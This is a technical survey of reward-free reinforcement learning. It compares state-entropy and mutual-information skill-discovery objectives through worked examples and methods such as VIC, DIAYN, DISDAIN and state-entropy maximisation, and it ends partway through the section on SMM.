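# State-entropy and mutual-information objectives for reward-free reinforcement learning

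## Learning without reward, and the two quantities to maximise

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by rewarding what it does. Usually a designer writes the reward for one task, and the agent learns to do little beyond that task. In reward-free reinforcement learning, the agent first practises in the environment without a task reward. The aim is for the agent to learn quickly when it is later given a task.

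Without a reward, the agent needs another objective to guide its practice, and many researchers use one of two quantities from information theory. State entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its visits over the states of the environment. The mutual information between states and skills measures how well an observer could tell, from the states alone, which of several behaviours the agent is carrying out. Maximising one can lead to different behaviour from maximising the other, as an example with four states shows, even though both seem to encourage the agent to do many different things.

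### The loop, with and without a task

At each time step, the agent observes a state s and picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ and returns a reward. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state; in current work it is a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards.

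Without a task reward, the agent can still interact with its environment, but training has nothing to maximise. The learning algorithm therefore computes its own reward, called an intrinsic reward, from the agent's experience. Many such algorithms keep past transitions (s, a, s′) in a replay buffer. Each training step draws a small random sample from it, called a minibatch, computes the intrinsic reward for those transitions and updates the policy. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same as with a task reward.

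Some methods also give the policy an extra input called a skill, z, which is a label or vector that the algorithm draws at random, typically once per episode. The policy becomes π(a|s,z), so one network can produce different behaviours for different values of z.

Any policy spends some share of its time in each state, and that share is its visitation distribution. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, write it as

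ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pₜ(s),

where Pₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the sum runs over all steps from t = 0. The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to one, so ρ is a proper probability distribution. It differs from the contents of the replay buffer, which mix the visits of the current policy with those of all the older policies still in store.

ρ is also an average over runs, so an even ρ does not mean that any single run is varied. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built a three-state environment in which one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that exactly maximises state entropy instead goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. The visits look well spread when averaged over many runs, but the agent does not learn the fact in any of them.

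### Pretrain, then fine-tune

Experiments usually have two phases. In the first, reward-free pretraining, the agent acts for a long time on intrinsic reward alone. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) allowed five million environment steps of pretraining on simulated control tasks. In the second phase, the experimenter reveals a task reward and fine-tunes the agent for far fewer steps.

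Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, gave their agents 100,000 steps for fine-tuning. The CIC agent had learned skills, so it first spent 4,000 steps, only four episodes, trying a grid of skill vectors to find the one that collected the most task reward. It then kept that skill fixed and trained its networks on the task reward for the remaining 96,000 steps. An agent without skills skips the search and fine-tunes its pretrained networks from the start.

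The case for maximising state entropy under this protocol is that nobody knows during pretraining which states will be rewarded. As Liu and Abbeel put it, a general strategy therefore has to reach, with high probability, any state that a later task might reward.

### Entropy, conditional entropy, mutual information

For a quantity X that takes finitely many values, entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

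with the sum over all values x. It is zero when one value is certain. It is largest when all n values are equally likely, and then it equals log n. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, base-2 logarithms in bits. State entropy, H(S), is this formula with the visitation distribution in the place of p.

With skills in play there are several distributions to keep apart. The algorithm draws skills from p(z), which most methods hold fixed. Each skill has its own visitation distribution, p(s|z). The distribution for the whole set of skills is their average, p(s) = Σ p(z) p(s|z). Conditional entropy measures the spread that remains inside the skills:

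H(S|Z) = −Σ p(s,z) log p(s|z).

H(S|Z) is the entropy of the states each skill visits, averaged over the skills. H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty about the skill after an observer has seen a state.

Mutual information compares the true joint distribution of states and skills with the one that would hold if the two had nothing to do with each other:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(s,z) log [ p(s,z) / (p(s) p(z)) ].

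The mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the state carries no information about the skill. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives an example in which an agent has three skills, which the paper calls options. The first always ends in state 1, and the other two always end in state 2. If the agent picks the options equally often, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. If it picks the first option half the time, the mutual information reaches its maximum of exactly 1 bit, the value for two perfectly distinguishable skills. The paper therefore interprets the mutual information as the logarithm of the number of different things the agent can reliably do.

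There is a theoretical argument for maximising mutual information before the task is known. According to *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021), under some assumptions, the average state distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information is the best one from which to learn a task when an adversary chooses the reward. The same analysis shows that the skills themselves generally don't include every policy that might turn out to be optimal.

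### One quantity, two forms

The joint probability p(s,z) factors in two ways. Put p(s,z) = p(s) p(z|s) into the definition, and p(s) cancels:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(s,z) log [ p(z|s) / p(z) ] = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

Put p(s,z) = p(z) p(s|z) into it instead, and p(z) cancels:

I(S;Z) = Σ p(s,z) log [ p(s|z) / p(s) ] = H(S) − H(S|Z).

Both lines are exact, so they give the same number for every policy, but they suggest different ways to read the objective. In the first, the skills should be varied and easy to infer from the states. In the second, the agent should visit many states overall while each skill stays predictable. The algebra is the same whatever S stands for, and papers differ in their choice. Gregor and colleagues used the state in which an option ends, and Laskin and colleagues used a pair of successive states.

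Gregor and colleagues wrote the form H(S) − H(S|Z) first and called the other, H(Z) − H(Z|S), "its reverse expression". Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) built on this in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, labelling the first form "forward" and the second "reverse". *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) still uses these labels.

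Other papers label the two forms differently. The "first formulation" in *Direct then Diffuse* (2021) starts with H(S), whereas the "first decomposition" of Laskin and colleagues starts with H(Z). *APS* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) uses the term "alternative direction" and in places prints the hybrids H(Z) − H(S|Z) and H(S) − H(Z|S), neither of which is mutual information. It is safer to name each form by its leading term, calling H(Z) − H(Z|S) the skill-entropy form and H(S) − H(S|Z) the state-entropy form.

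### When the states are continuous

For continuous variables, such as a robot's position or joint angle, an integral over a probability density replaces the sum in the entropy formula. The result is called differential entropy, and it lacks some of the useful properties of discrete entropy.

Changing the units in which a continuous state is measured changes its entropy, H(S), but not its mutual information with the skill. If an agent spreads its visits evenly over a track half a metre long, H(S) is log 0.5 = −0.69 nats in metres and log 50 = 3.91 nats in centimetres. If two equally likely skills each cover their own half of the track evenly, H(S|Z) is log 0.25 = −1.39 nats in metres and log 25 = 3.22 nats in centimetres. The mutual information, H(S) − H(S|Z), is log 2 = 0.69 nats in both units.

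A change of units adds the same constant to every policy's entropy, so it does not affect their ranking. Coordinates that stretch some regions more than others can change the ranking, because a policy then gains entropy by spending time where the stretching is strongest. Mutual information stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, because the stretching adds the same average amount to H(S) and H(S|Z), which cancels in the subtraction. Maximising state entropy on a continuous space therefore involves choosing, knowingly or not, how to measure distance in it.

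### Four states and two skills

We return to a finite case, in which the environment has four states and the algorithm draws each of two skills with probability 1/2. We ignore the few steps the agent needs to get from its starting point to wherever the skill takes it.

In case A, each skill takes the agent to a different state and keeps it there. The agent uses only two of the four states, equally often, so H(S) = log 2. The skill determines the state, so H(S|Z) = 0 and the mutual information is log 2.

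In case B, each skill divides its time evenly between two states of its own. The agent now visits all four states equally often, so H(S) rises to log 4. But knowing the skill leaves two equally likely states, so H(S|Z) also rises, from 0 to log 2. The mutual information is still log 4 − log 2 = log 2.

The skill-entropy form gives the same answer with a shorter calculation. In both cases the state determines the skill, so H(Z|S) = 0 and I(S;Z) = H(Z) = log 2. The hybrid formulas give the wrong values in case B, 0 and log 4. The last column of the table adds a variant with four equally likely skills, each in its own state.

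| | Case A | Case B | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in use | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| H(Z) | log 2 | log 2 | log 4 |
| H(Z∣S) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H(S) | log 2 | log 4 | log 4 |
| H(S∣Z) | 0 | log 2 | 0 |
| I(S;Z) | log 2 | log 2 | log 4 |

An agent that maximises state entropy prefers B to A. An agent that maximises mutual information has no reason to prefer either, because A already reaches the maximum. Mutual information cannot exceed H(Z), which is at most log 2 for two skills. The same holds when the objective is written as H(S) − H(S|Z). The H(S) term rewards coverage, meaning how much of the state space the agent visits, but once the skills are perfectly distinguishable, H(S) = H(Z) + H(S|Z). If a skill then raises H(S) by spreading out over states that only it visits, H(S|Z) rises by the same amount and the objective does not change.

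Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures*, give a similar example in a grid maze. They compare four skills that occupy one cell each with four that occupy two cells each, and the mutual information is log 4 in both cases. Yang and colleagues state more generally that whenever H(Z) is smaller than H(S), the maximum of the objective is H(Z), whatever the value of H(S). Their proof assumes that H(Z|S) is never negative, which holds for a finite set of skills but can fail for the continuous skill vectors that they also allow. They report that in locomotion tasks the counterpart of case A is a set of distinct static poses, which a classifier can tell apart even though the robot stays in place.

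With four skills, the tie disappears. The maximum mutual information is now log 4, and because mutual information also cannot exceed H(S), the agent can reach that maximum only by using all four states equally often. Maximising mutual information therefore also produces full coverage. Laskin and colleagues make a similar point about large skill spaces, and add that earlier methods kept their skill spaces far smaller than the state space because an accurate classifier of skills is otherwise hard to learn. Real environments therefore mostly resemble cases A and B, with many more states than skills.

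Trained agents can also have high state entropy but relatively low mutual information. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) reports estimates of both for the final policies of several methods in a maze. CIC, the method of Laskin and colleagues, had the largest state entropy but much lower mutual information than the other skill-discovery methods. This is a little surprising, since CIC's stated aim is to maximise mutual information. The exact identity cannot explain the result, so the cause is probably approximation. The distributions p(z|s), p(s|z) and p(s) are unknown, so algorithms must use learned or sampled substitutes. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) attributes the differences between methods to such choices, because the two forms are equivalent. The earliest deep-learning methods started from the skill-entropy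 form, where H(Z) is constant and a classifier can learn to approximate p(z|s), the only unknown.

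## 2016 to 2018: skills that a classifier can tell apart

Computing p(z|s), the probability of a skill given the state, would require running every skill and counting how often each one visits each state, which is impractical in a large environment. Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), by Gregor and colleagues, instead trained a network q(z|s) to guess the skill from the state, and rewarded the agent when the guess was right. Later papers call such a network a discriminator. In 2018, DIAYN applied the same idea to simulated robots, and much of the later work on skill discovery builds on its reward.

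### From conditional entropy to a reward

The unknown term is −H(Z|S), the average of log p(z|s). Putting q in the place of p splits this average into two parts:

−H(Z|S) = E[log q(z|s)] + E[KL(p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s))].

Here E is an average over skills drawn from p(z) and the states they visit. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the discriminator's guess is from the true distribution in a given state. It is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the right-hand side. Adding H(Z) = −E[log p(z)] to both sides gives the variational lower bound

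I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)].

In case A of the four-state example, the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the bound is log 0.9 + log 2 = 0.59 nats. If it has learned nothing and always gives the correct skill a probability of 0.5, the bound is 0, although the skills are equally distinct in both cases.

Training can raise the bound by updating either the discriminator or the policy, so the two networks are trained cooperatively. Supervised learning brings q closer to p, which shrinks the gap between the bound and the mutual information. This needs no manual labelling, because the skill that the algorithm sampled is the label. Reinforcement learning with log q(z|s) − log p(z) as the intrinsic reward moves the policy towards states where the discriminator can identify the skill.

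### Variational Intrinsic Control

In VIC, a skill runs until the policy picks a termination action. The discriminator takes the starting and final states as input, and the agent receives a single reward at the end. VIC can also learn the skill distribution p(z) by raising the probability of skills that earned a high reward.

Gregor and colleagues first tested VIC on a grid where the agent could step in four directions or stay put, and a random push followed each step with probability 0.2. They used 30 skills with a fixed uniform distribution, so the reward approached log 30 = 3.4 nats when the discriminator assigned the correct skill a probability near 1. After training, each skill led to its own small region of the grid.

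The method was hard to scale. It worked with a linear function approximator and a small set of skills, but failed when the researchers switched to neural networks. They got it to work by alternating between training the policy with the reward fixed and training the reward with the policy fixed. With continuous skills, only some runs succeeded.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) therefore proposed a second version without skill labels. One network chooses actions, and another guesses each action after seeing the final observation. The reward is the second network's log-probability for each action minus the first's, summed over the steps. In a 25 × 25 grid with four rooms, this version reached 6.0 nats, or about 403 distinguishable end states. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this version's reward is biased when the environment is random, and that the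 bias can worsen training.

### DIAYN: recognisable states, random actions

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, abbreviated DIAYN, started from a longer objective:

F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S),

where A is the action. The middle term favours varied actions when all skills are taken together. The last term penalises skills that differ only in their actions. An outside observer cannot tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup does not move, so a difference of that kind should not count. Since I(A;Z|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z), the H(A|S) terms cancel:

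F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

Each skill should therefore be easy to recognise from the states it visits while acting as randomly as possible. Together, these requirements are meant to push skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another will often enter the other's states.

The algorithm draws one of K skills with equal probability, so −log p(z) = log K, and the reward is

r = log q(z|s) + log K.

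The reinforcement learning algorithm soft actor-critic maximizes the term H(A|S,Z), since it already adds action entropy to the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues gave this term a weight of 0.1, and also tested other weights on a point robot in a box. At low weights, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. Raising the weight spread the visits more widely, until the skills became hard to tell apart.

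The training loop is short:

1. Draw a skill z at the start of an episode and keep it until the end.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action from the current state and z, and observe the next state.
3. Compute the reward from the discriminator's output for that state.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic on this reward plus the weighted action entropy.
5. Update the discriminator so that it gives z a higher probability in that state.

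The constant log K does not depend on the policy, but it matters when an episode can end early. Because log q(z|s) is never positive, an agent without the constant would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. With the constant, the reward is at least zero wherever the discriminator does no worse than chance, and a longer episode earns more. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the constant partly to encourage the agent to "stay alive", though it later made their results harder to interpret.

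### What DIAYN changed from VIC

DIAYN keeps the skill distribution p(z) fixed. If the policy and discriminator don't change, the bound is highest when p(z) is proportional to exp(E[log q(z|s)]), where the average is over the states of skill z. If the discriminator gives one skill a probability of 0.9 in all of its states and another skill only 0.3, maximising the bound means sampling the first skill three times as often. This is optimal for the current skills, but the weaker skill then gets a third as much practice as the better one and falls further behind.

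Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with 50 skills on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, driving a car up a hill, and controlling the half-cheetah, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. They measured the effective number of skills, exp(H(Z)), which stays at 50 when the distribution over skills is fixed. When the algorithm learned the distribution, the effective number fell by a factor of about ten.

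They present this as VIC collapsing to a handful of skills, but they ran DIAYN with a learned skill distribution, p(z). Gregor and colleagues, who invented VIC, had fixed the distribution in their own test with 30 skills. Achiam, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms*, therefore treat the fixed distribution as the standard form of VIC. The experiment is good evidence against learning p(z) in this way, but weaker evidence about VIC as Gregor and colleagues used it.

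DIAYN also rewards the agent at every state, whereas VIC rewards it only at the final one. Achiam and colleagues compared the two with 64 skills, the same underlying learning algorithm and a fixed skill distribution. DIAYN learned faster, which they attribute to its more frequent reward. The two methods produced similar behaviours, although DIAYN's skills were somewhat more likely to move to a fixed target state and stay there. Skills can still share part of a path even though DIAYN judges each state separately. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, the agent started in a narrow hallway, and its skills shared the hallway so they could spread out in the room beyond.

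The remaining change is the action-entropy term. Some evidence that it helps comes from 600 imitation tasks. In each task, the researchers gave the discriminator the states of an unfamiliar trajectory and ran the skill to which it assigned the highest probability. Skills trained with less action entropy copied the trajectories slightly less closely than standard DIAYN skills. Learning the skill distribution also made the imitation worse.

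### The optimum in a gridworld

Eysenbach and colleagues work out which skills the objective favours on an N × N grid with two skills and four movement actions. They assume that each skill's visits within an episode match its long-run distribution exactly, which holds if episodes are infinitely long. If each skill covers its own half of the grid evenly, the discriminator can always identify it, and I(S;Z) reaches its maximum of log 2.

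The main text calls this even partition the unique optimum, but the appendix proves a weaker result. Without the action-entropy term, the partition is one of many optima, because two skills that each stay in a different cell also reach log 2. With the term at full weight, the partition falls short of the optimum by at most log 4 / (2N), or 0.07 nats for a 10 × 10 grid. The shortfall comes from cells along the border, where a skill must avoid the actions that would take it into the other half. The objective therefore favours short borders and borders at bottlenecks such as doorways.

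In this grid, the action-entropy term breaks the tie between cases A and B in the four-state example. An agent that moves at random cannot stay in one cell, so it has to spread out. This works only if actions have an effect. Viteri and colleagues construct an environment with two skills and three actions in which actions have no effect after the first move. Each skill starts with an action that takes it to its own state, which it can never leave, and then acts at random. The discriminator can identify the skill and the action entropy is as high as possible, so the objective reaches its maximum of log 2 + α log 3, where α is the weight of the entropy term. Yet a policy that starts with an information-gathering action explores strictly better than any set of skills that maximises the objective.

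### The robot experiments

DIAYN became well known for its results on simulated robots, which learned without any task reward. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to flip. The hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to balance, hop and dive. The ant, a four-legged robot with 111 observed quantities, learned to jump and to walk along curves.

Eysenbach and colleagues then scored the skills with the standard task rewards, which depend mainly on forward movement. Several hopper skills scored at least 1,000, while algorithms trained directly on the task typically reached 1,000 to 3,000. None of the ant's skills scored above 1,000, and an ant that does nothing scores close to that because the task gives a bonus for survival.

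For fine-tuning, "Diversity Is All You Need" took the skill with the highest task reward and started ordinary training from its networks. This learned the task faster than starting from random networks on all three robots, averaged over five random seeds. The comparison leaves out the pretraining steps, on the assumption that only the task reward is hard to obtain.

A higher-level policy also used the skills, choosing one to run for a fixed number of steps before choosing again. The half-cheetah had to clear hurdles 25 centimetres high and three metres apart, with a new choice every 10 steps. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order, at the corners of a square with four-metre sides, with a new choice every 100 steps and a reward of 1 per waypoint. On both tasks the two-level agent outperformed the standard algorithms soft actor-critic and TRPO, as well as VIME, which adds an exploration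 bonus. The ant did better still when the discriminator saw only the position of its centre of mass, but this required a person to decide in advance what kind of difference between skills mattered.

Achiam and colleagues were less successful with a similar design. They trained an ant with VALOR, their variant in which the discriminator reads a whole trajectory, and then used its skills in a maze. The two-level agent learned only about as well as one trained from scratch. On a complex simulated toddler, their method had learned only 40 behaviours after 15,000 training iterations, and the movements looked extremely unnatural. They argue that information theory alone does not favour the tiny fraction of possible movements that people find natural.

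### A reward with a ceiling

The discriminator's probability cannot exceed 1, so DIAYN's reward cannot exceed log K. For 50 skills the ceiling is 3.91 nats per step.

| Probability the discriminator gives the correct skill | Reward with 50 skills, in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | −3.00 |
| 0.02 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 |
| 0.9 | 3.81 |
| 0.99 | 3.90 |
| 1 | 3.91 |

Once the discriminator gives a skill a probability of 0.9, the skill can gain at most another 0.11 nats per step, however far it travels. The result can resemble case A. Laskin and colleagues describe a 10 × 10 grid in which four skills reach the maximum on four cells next to the starting point.

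Adding skills raises the upper bound on mutual information, to 6.91 nats for 1,000 skills, but makes training harder. Achiam and colleagues found that VIC, DIAYN and VALOR all worked poorly with a large number of skills. They therefore started with few skills and increased the number by about half whenever the discriminator's probability for the correct skill reached roughly 0.86. With this schedule, a point robot learned hundreds of skills that the discriminator could distinguish. The researchers caution that the agent may only have divided the same behaviours more finely, and report that agents in complex environments tend to concentrate their skills in a narrow part of the state space.

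A more recent approach makes skills harder to distinguish by trivial differences. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) keeps the same bound but uses several discriminators, each of which receives a different part of the observation and computes its own reward. A skill that stands out in only one respect should no longer earn the full reward, although the reward from each discriminator still has a ceiling.

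### Unfamiliar states earn nothing

The discriminator learns only from states the agent has already visited. In an unfamiliar state it may do no better than chance, which makes the reward 0, or it may be confidently wrong, which makes the reward negative. An agent with 50 skills that earns 3.81 nats per step in a familiar region may therefore lose all of that reward when it leaves, until the discriminator has learned about the new region. Gregor and colleagues had already noticed this problem in 2016, writing that VIC "seems to fail to push into new state regions".

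Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, call the problem pessimistic exploration. They point out that a discriminator can be unsure because two skills visit the same state or because it has too little data. DIAYN's reward is low in both cases. The agent should avoid overlapping skills, but it should seek out states with too little data, since the discriminator learns from those visits.

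Their method, DISDAIN, trains several discriminators from different random starting points and adds a bonus for disagreement:

bonus = H(average of the discriminators' guesses) − average of H(each discriminator's guess).

Suppose there are two discriminators and two skills. If both discriminators assign each skill a probability of 0.5 because the skills overlap, each prediction has entropy log 2, and so does their average, so the bonus is 0. If one assigns probability 1 to skill 1 and the other assigns probability 1 to skill 2, each prediction has entropy 0 but their average has entropy log 2, so the bonus is log 2 = 0.69 nats. Discriminators tend to disagree like this in states where they lack data, and the disagreement disappears with more visits.

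Strouse and colleagues tested DISDAIN in a grid of four rooms, where an agent could reach 103 of the 104 cells within its 20 steps. They gave the agent 128 skills to learn and estimated how many it had learned by exponentiating the average reward. Without a bonus, agents learned fewer than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, with the best runs reaching about 90.

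A simple bonus for rarely visited cells did about as well as DISDAIN on this grid. The 57 Atari games are a more informative test because counting visits is impractical there. DISDAIN increased the number of skills on these games. Random network distillation, a common substitute for counting, did not help significantly, and its best weight was close to zero. Training several discriminators without rewarding their disagreement did not help significantly either.

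DISDAIN does not remove the log K ceiling, and its bonus is temporary. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) argues that the first skills to reach a new region use up its bonus. If the other skills stay in a familiar region, the discriminators already agree there, and nothing pushes those skills to leave.

Discriminators can also have trouble learning anything at the start of training. In the experiments of *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026), the agent and the objects around it began each episode in random positions. DIAYN needed a fixed vector for each skill, which shifts the policy's preferences among actions, to learn distinguishable skills there. This is probably because the random starting positions affect the states far more than the skill does early in training, so the discriminator has little signal to learn from until something makes the skills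 behave differently.

### The hopper test

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues questioned how much of DIAYN's success on robots came from its objective. In the OpenAI Gym environments that Eysenbach and colleagues used, a hopper episode ends when the robot loses its balance, whereas in the DeepMind Control suite it always lasts 1,000 steps.

Laskin and colleagues trained DIAYN on both versions, alongside an agent that received a constant reward of 1 at every step. They also included ICM, a curiosity method that rewards states its model predicts badly. The researchers used the task reward only to score the agents' behaviour after training. In the Gym version, DIAYN scored higher than ICM, and the constant-reward agent scored higher than both. In the version with fixed episodes, DIAYN and the constant-reward agent scored close to zero, while ICM did not.

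A constant reward doesn't depend on skill or state, so it can teach a robot to balance only because falling ends the episode and cuts off the reward. DIAYN's reward is mostly positive once the discriminator is better than chance, so it gives the same incentive to stay upright. The agent can therefore learn something about the task from the rule that ends the episode, even without receiving the task reward.

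The test covers only one robot and does not explain all of Eysenbach and colleagues' results. DIAYN still learned to run in Gym's half-cheetah environment, where a fall does not end the episode. But the hopper's high scores are weak evidence that distinguishable skills lead to useful movement. DIAYN's low ranking on the later common benchmark, which uses fixed-length episodes, fits this explanation.

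### Tightening the bound

Many researchers responded to these problems by adding a bonus or replacing mutual information altogether. Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2025), in *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment*, argue that the objective was sound but the bound was too loose. In VIC and DIAYN, the discriminator learns to recognise the skills of the current policy. The algorithm then uses the same discriminator to evaluate a different policy, even if that policy's skills lead to other states. As a result, the bound underestimates how distinct the new skills are, and the algorithm is unlikely to adopt them. Strouse and colleagues describe much the same gap between q and p, but they reward the agent for visiting states where the gap is probably large, while Levy and colleagues try to close the gap for each policy before evaluating that policy.

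The method makes the discriminator's prediction depend on the skill policy's parameters. An actor network takes the starting observation and outputs all of these parameters at once. Its reward is the lower bound computed for the resulting policy. A single discriminator would need thousands of parameters as input, so the method trains a separate discriminator for each parameter, varying that one while the others stay fixed. A separate critic for each parameter then estimates how changing it would affect the bound, and the method updates the actor using the combined estimates.

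The table gives the bound, in nats, that each method reached in three of Levy and colleagues' six environments. The "ordinary discriminator" version is their method with only the dependence on the policy removed.

| Method | Room, position observed | Room, seen as an image | Pushing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | 8.0 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| The same, ordinary discriminator | 4.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
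| VIC | 4.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| DIAYN | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

A value of 8.0 nats corresponds to about 2,980 distinct skills, and 4.1 nats to about 60. The values can be this high because the skills here are continuous vectors, so no fixed K limits the reward. Comparing the top two rows is most informative because only the discriminator differs.

DIAYN's negative values are harder to interpret. Mutual information cannot be negative, so DIAYN's discriminator must have been poor, and the skills may have been more distinct than these estimates imply. The conditions were also difficult for DIAYN, because each skill lasted only seven actions and could start almost anywhere in the environment.

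The improvement requires a lot of computation because the method needs a learned model of how the environment responds to actions, and the number of discriminators grows with the size of the policy. Levy and colleagues chose simple environments partly to limit this computation, and did not test the method on the robots for which DIAYN is known. Their results show that an agent trained with a looser bound can miss many of the skills available in a small room, but whether a tighter bound would also get a hopper to move remains untested.

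*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the discriminator bound to estimate a state's empowerment, the largest mutual information between skills and future states that an agent can achieve from that state. One policy learns skills, and its average expected reward from a state is a lower bound on that state's empowerment. A second policy then learns to reach states where the estimate is high, a use that Gregor and colleagues had already suggested for VIC. In the survival game Crafter, with a discriminator whose only input was the agent's inventory, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

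## 2018 to 2019: state entropy becomes the objective

Once a discriminator can recognise a skill, training gives the skill little further reward for covering more states. Two groups therefore maximised state entropy instead, training agents to visit states as evenly as possible. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm with a proof that it converges. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2019) introduces a closely related method, SMM, and reports tests on simulated and real robots.

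### A reward that depends on the policy

State entropy is the average of −log ρ(s) under the visitation distribution ρ, so it looks like an ordinary reinforcement learning objective with the reward

r(s) = −log ρ(s),

which is high in rarely visited states. But an ordinary reward stays the same while the policy changes, and this one does not. As soon as the agent starts visiting a rare state more often, the reward there falls.

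As a small example of the difficulty, suppose an agent starts in a middle state, can go left or right, and returns to the middle after either move. Whichever way it goes, it spends half its time in the middle. If it always goes left, it spends the other half in the left state, and H(S) = log 2 = 0.69 nats. If it flips a coin each time, it spends a quarter of its time in each of the left and right states, and H(S) rises to 1.04 nats, the maximum here.

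Suppose the algorithm computes the reward for the "always left" policy and holds it fixed. The right state has no visits, so its reward is unboundedly large, and the best response is to always go right. Recomputing the reward for that policy makes "always left" the best response again, so the algorithm alternates between the two policies forever.

Starting from the correct reward doesn't solve the problem either. The reward computed from the coin-flipping policy is 0.69 in the middle and 1.39 on each side. "Always left" averages 1.04 on this reward, the same as flipping a coin. Every problem with a fixed reward has a deterministic solution, so a reinforcement learning algorithm may return "always left" as optimal, although its state entropy is only 0.69.

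### Hazan and colleagues: mix the policies

State entropy is not a concave function of the policy, so improving the policy step by step can lead to a poor local optimum. Hazan and colleagues show the non-concavity with a six-state environment in which two policies each reach three final states with equal probability. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that reaches those states with unequal probabilities, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply.

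Entropy is, however, a concave function of the visitation distribution. The distributions that an agent can achieve also form a convex set, defined by the linear condition that the visits flowing into a state match the visits flowing out. In a small, fully known environment, maximising entropy is therefore a standard convex optimisation problem over visitation distributions. For larger or unknown environments, Hazan and colleagues used the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs only a way to solve ordinary reinforcement learning problems:

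1. Estimate the visitation distribution of the current mixture of policies.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective at that distribution and use it as a fixed reward. For entropy, the gradient is −log ρ(s) − 1, which is the reward above minus a constant.
3. Find a policy that is nearly optimal for this reward.
4. Add it to the mixture with a small weight η, and multiply the weights of all the earlier policies by 1 − η.

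To use a mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. The mixture's visitation distribution is the weighted average of the policies' distributions. In the three-state example, mixing "always left" and "always right" in equal parts gives a state entropy of 1.04 nats, compared with 0.69 for each policy alone.

The proof relies on the fact that a concave function lies below its tangent. Up to the planner's error, the new policy does at least as well on the gradient reward as the best possible policy, so each round closes about a fraction η of the remaining gap. Each step also adds an error of order η², so η has to be small.

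The guarantee assumes that the planner finds a policy within a set tolerance of the best one for any given reward, and that the density estimate is within another tolerance of the true density in every state. It also assumes a smooth objective, whose gradient is bounded by B and changes at a rate of at most β. Under these conditions, the mixture comes within ε of the optimum after about (10β/ε) log(10B/ε) rounds, regardless of the number of states.

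Entropy itself is not smooth, because its gradient is infinite in a state with no visits. Hazan and colleagues replaced log ρ(s) by log(ρ(s) + σ), with a small constant σ, and this brings the number of states n back into the bound, which becomes

(400 n/ε²) log(10 log n / ε).

For 100 states and an error of 0.1 nats, this comes to about 25 million rounds, each of which requires solving a full planning problem. If the agent must also learn how the environment works, the number of episodes includes a term that grows as n³/ε⁶, so halving the error can take 64 times as many episodes.

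These are worst-case figures, and the experiments needed only a few rounds. The researchers tested a car on a hill, a pendulum and the four-legged ant robot, and estimated density by counting visits to grid cells. For the ant, they kept the horizontal position and used a random projection to reduce the other 27 numbers to five. Entropy rose with each round on all three tasks, and as the mixture grew, the ant reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. The experiments show that the method works, but they compared it only with an agent that acted at random, not with other ways of exploring.

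### SMM: a game between a policy and a density model

Lee and colleagues started from a slightly more general goal. A designer chooses a target distribution p*(s), and the agent learns to visit states in those proportions by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence from ρ to p*. With the sign reversed, this means maximising

−KL(ρ ‖ p*) = E[log p*(s)] + H(S),

where E is an average over the states the policy visits. If the target is uniform, the first term is a constant and only state entropy remains. A non-uniform target can express prior knowledge, such as a low probability for dangerous states. Without the entropy term, the agent would simply go to the most probable target state and stay there.

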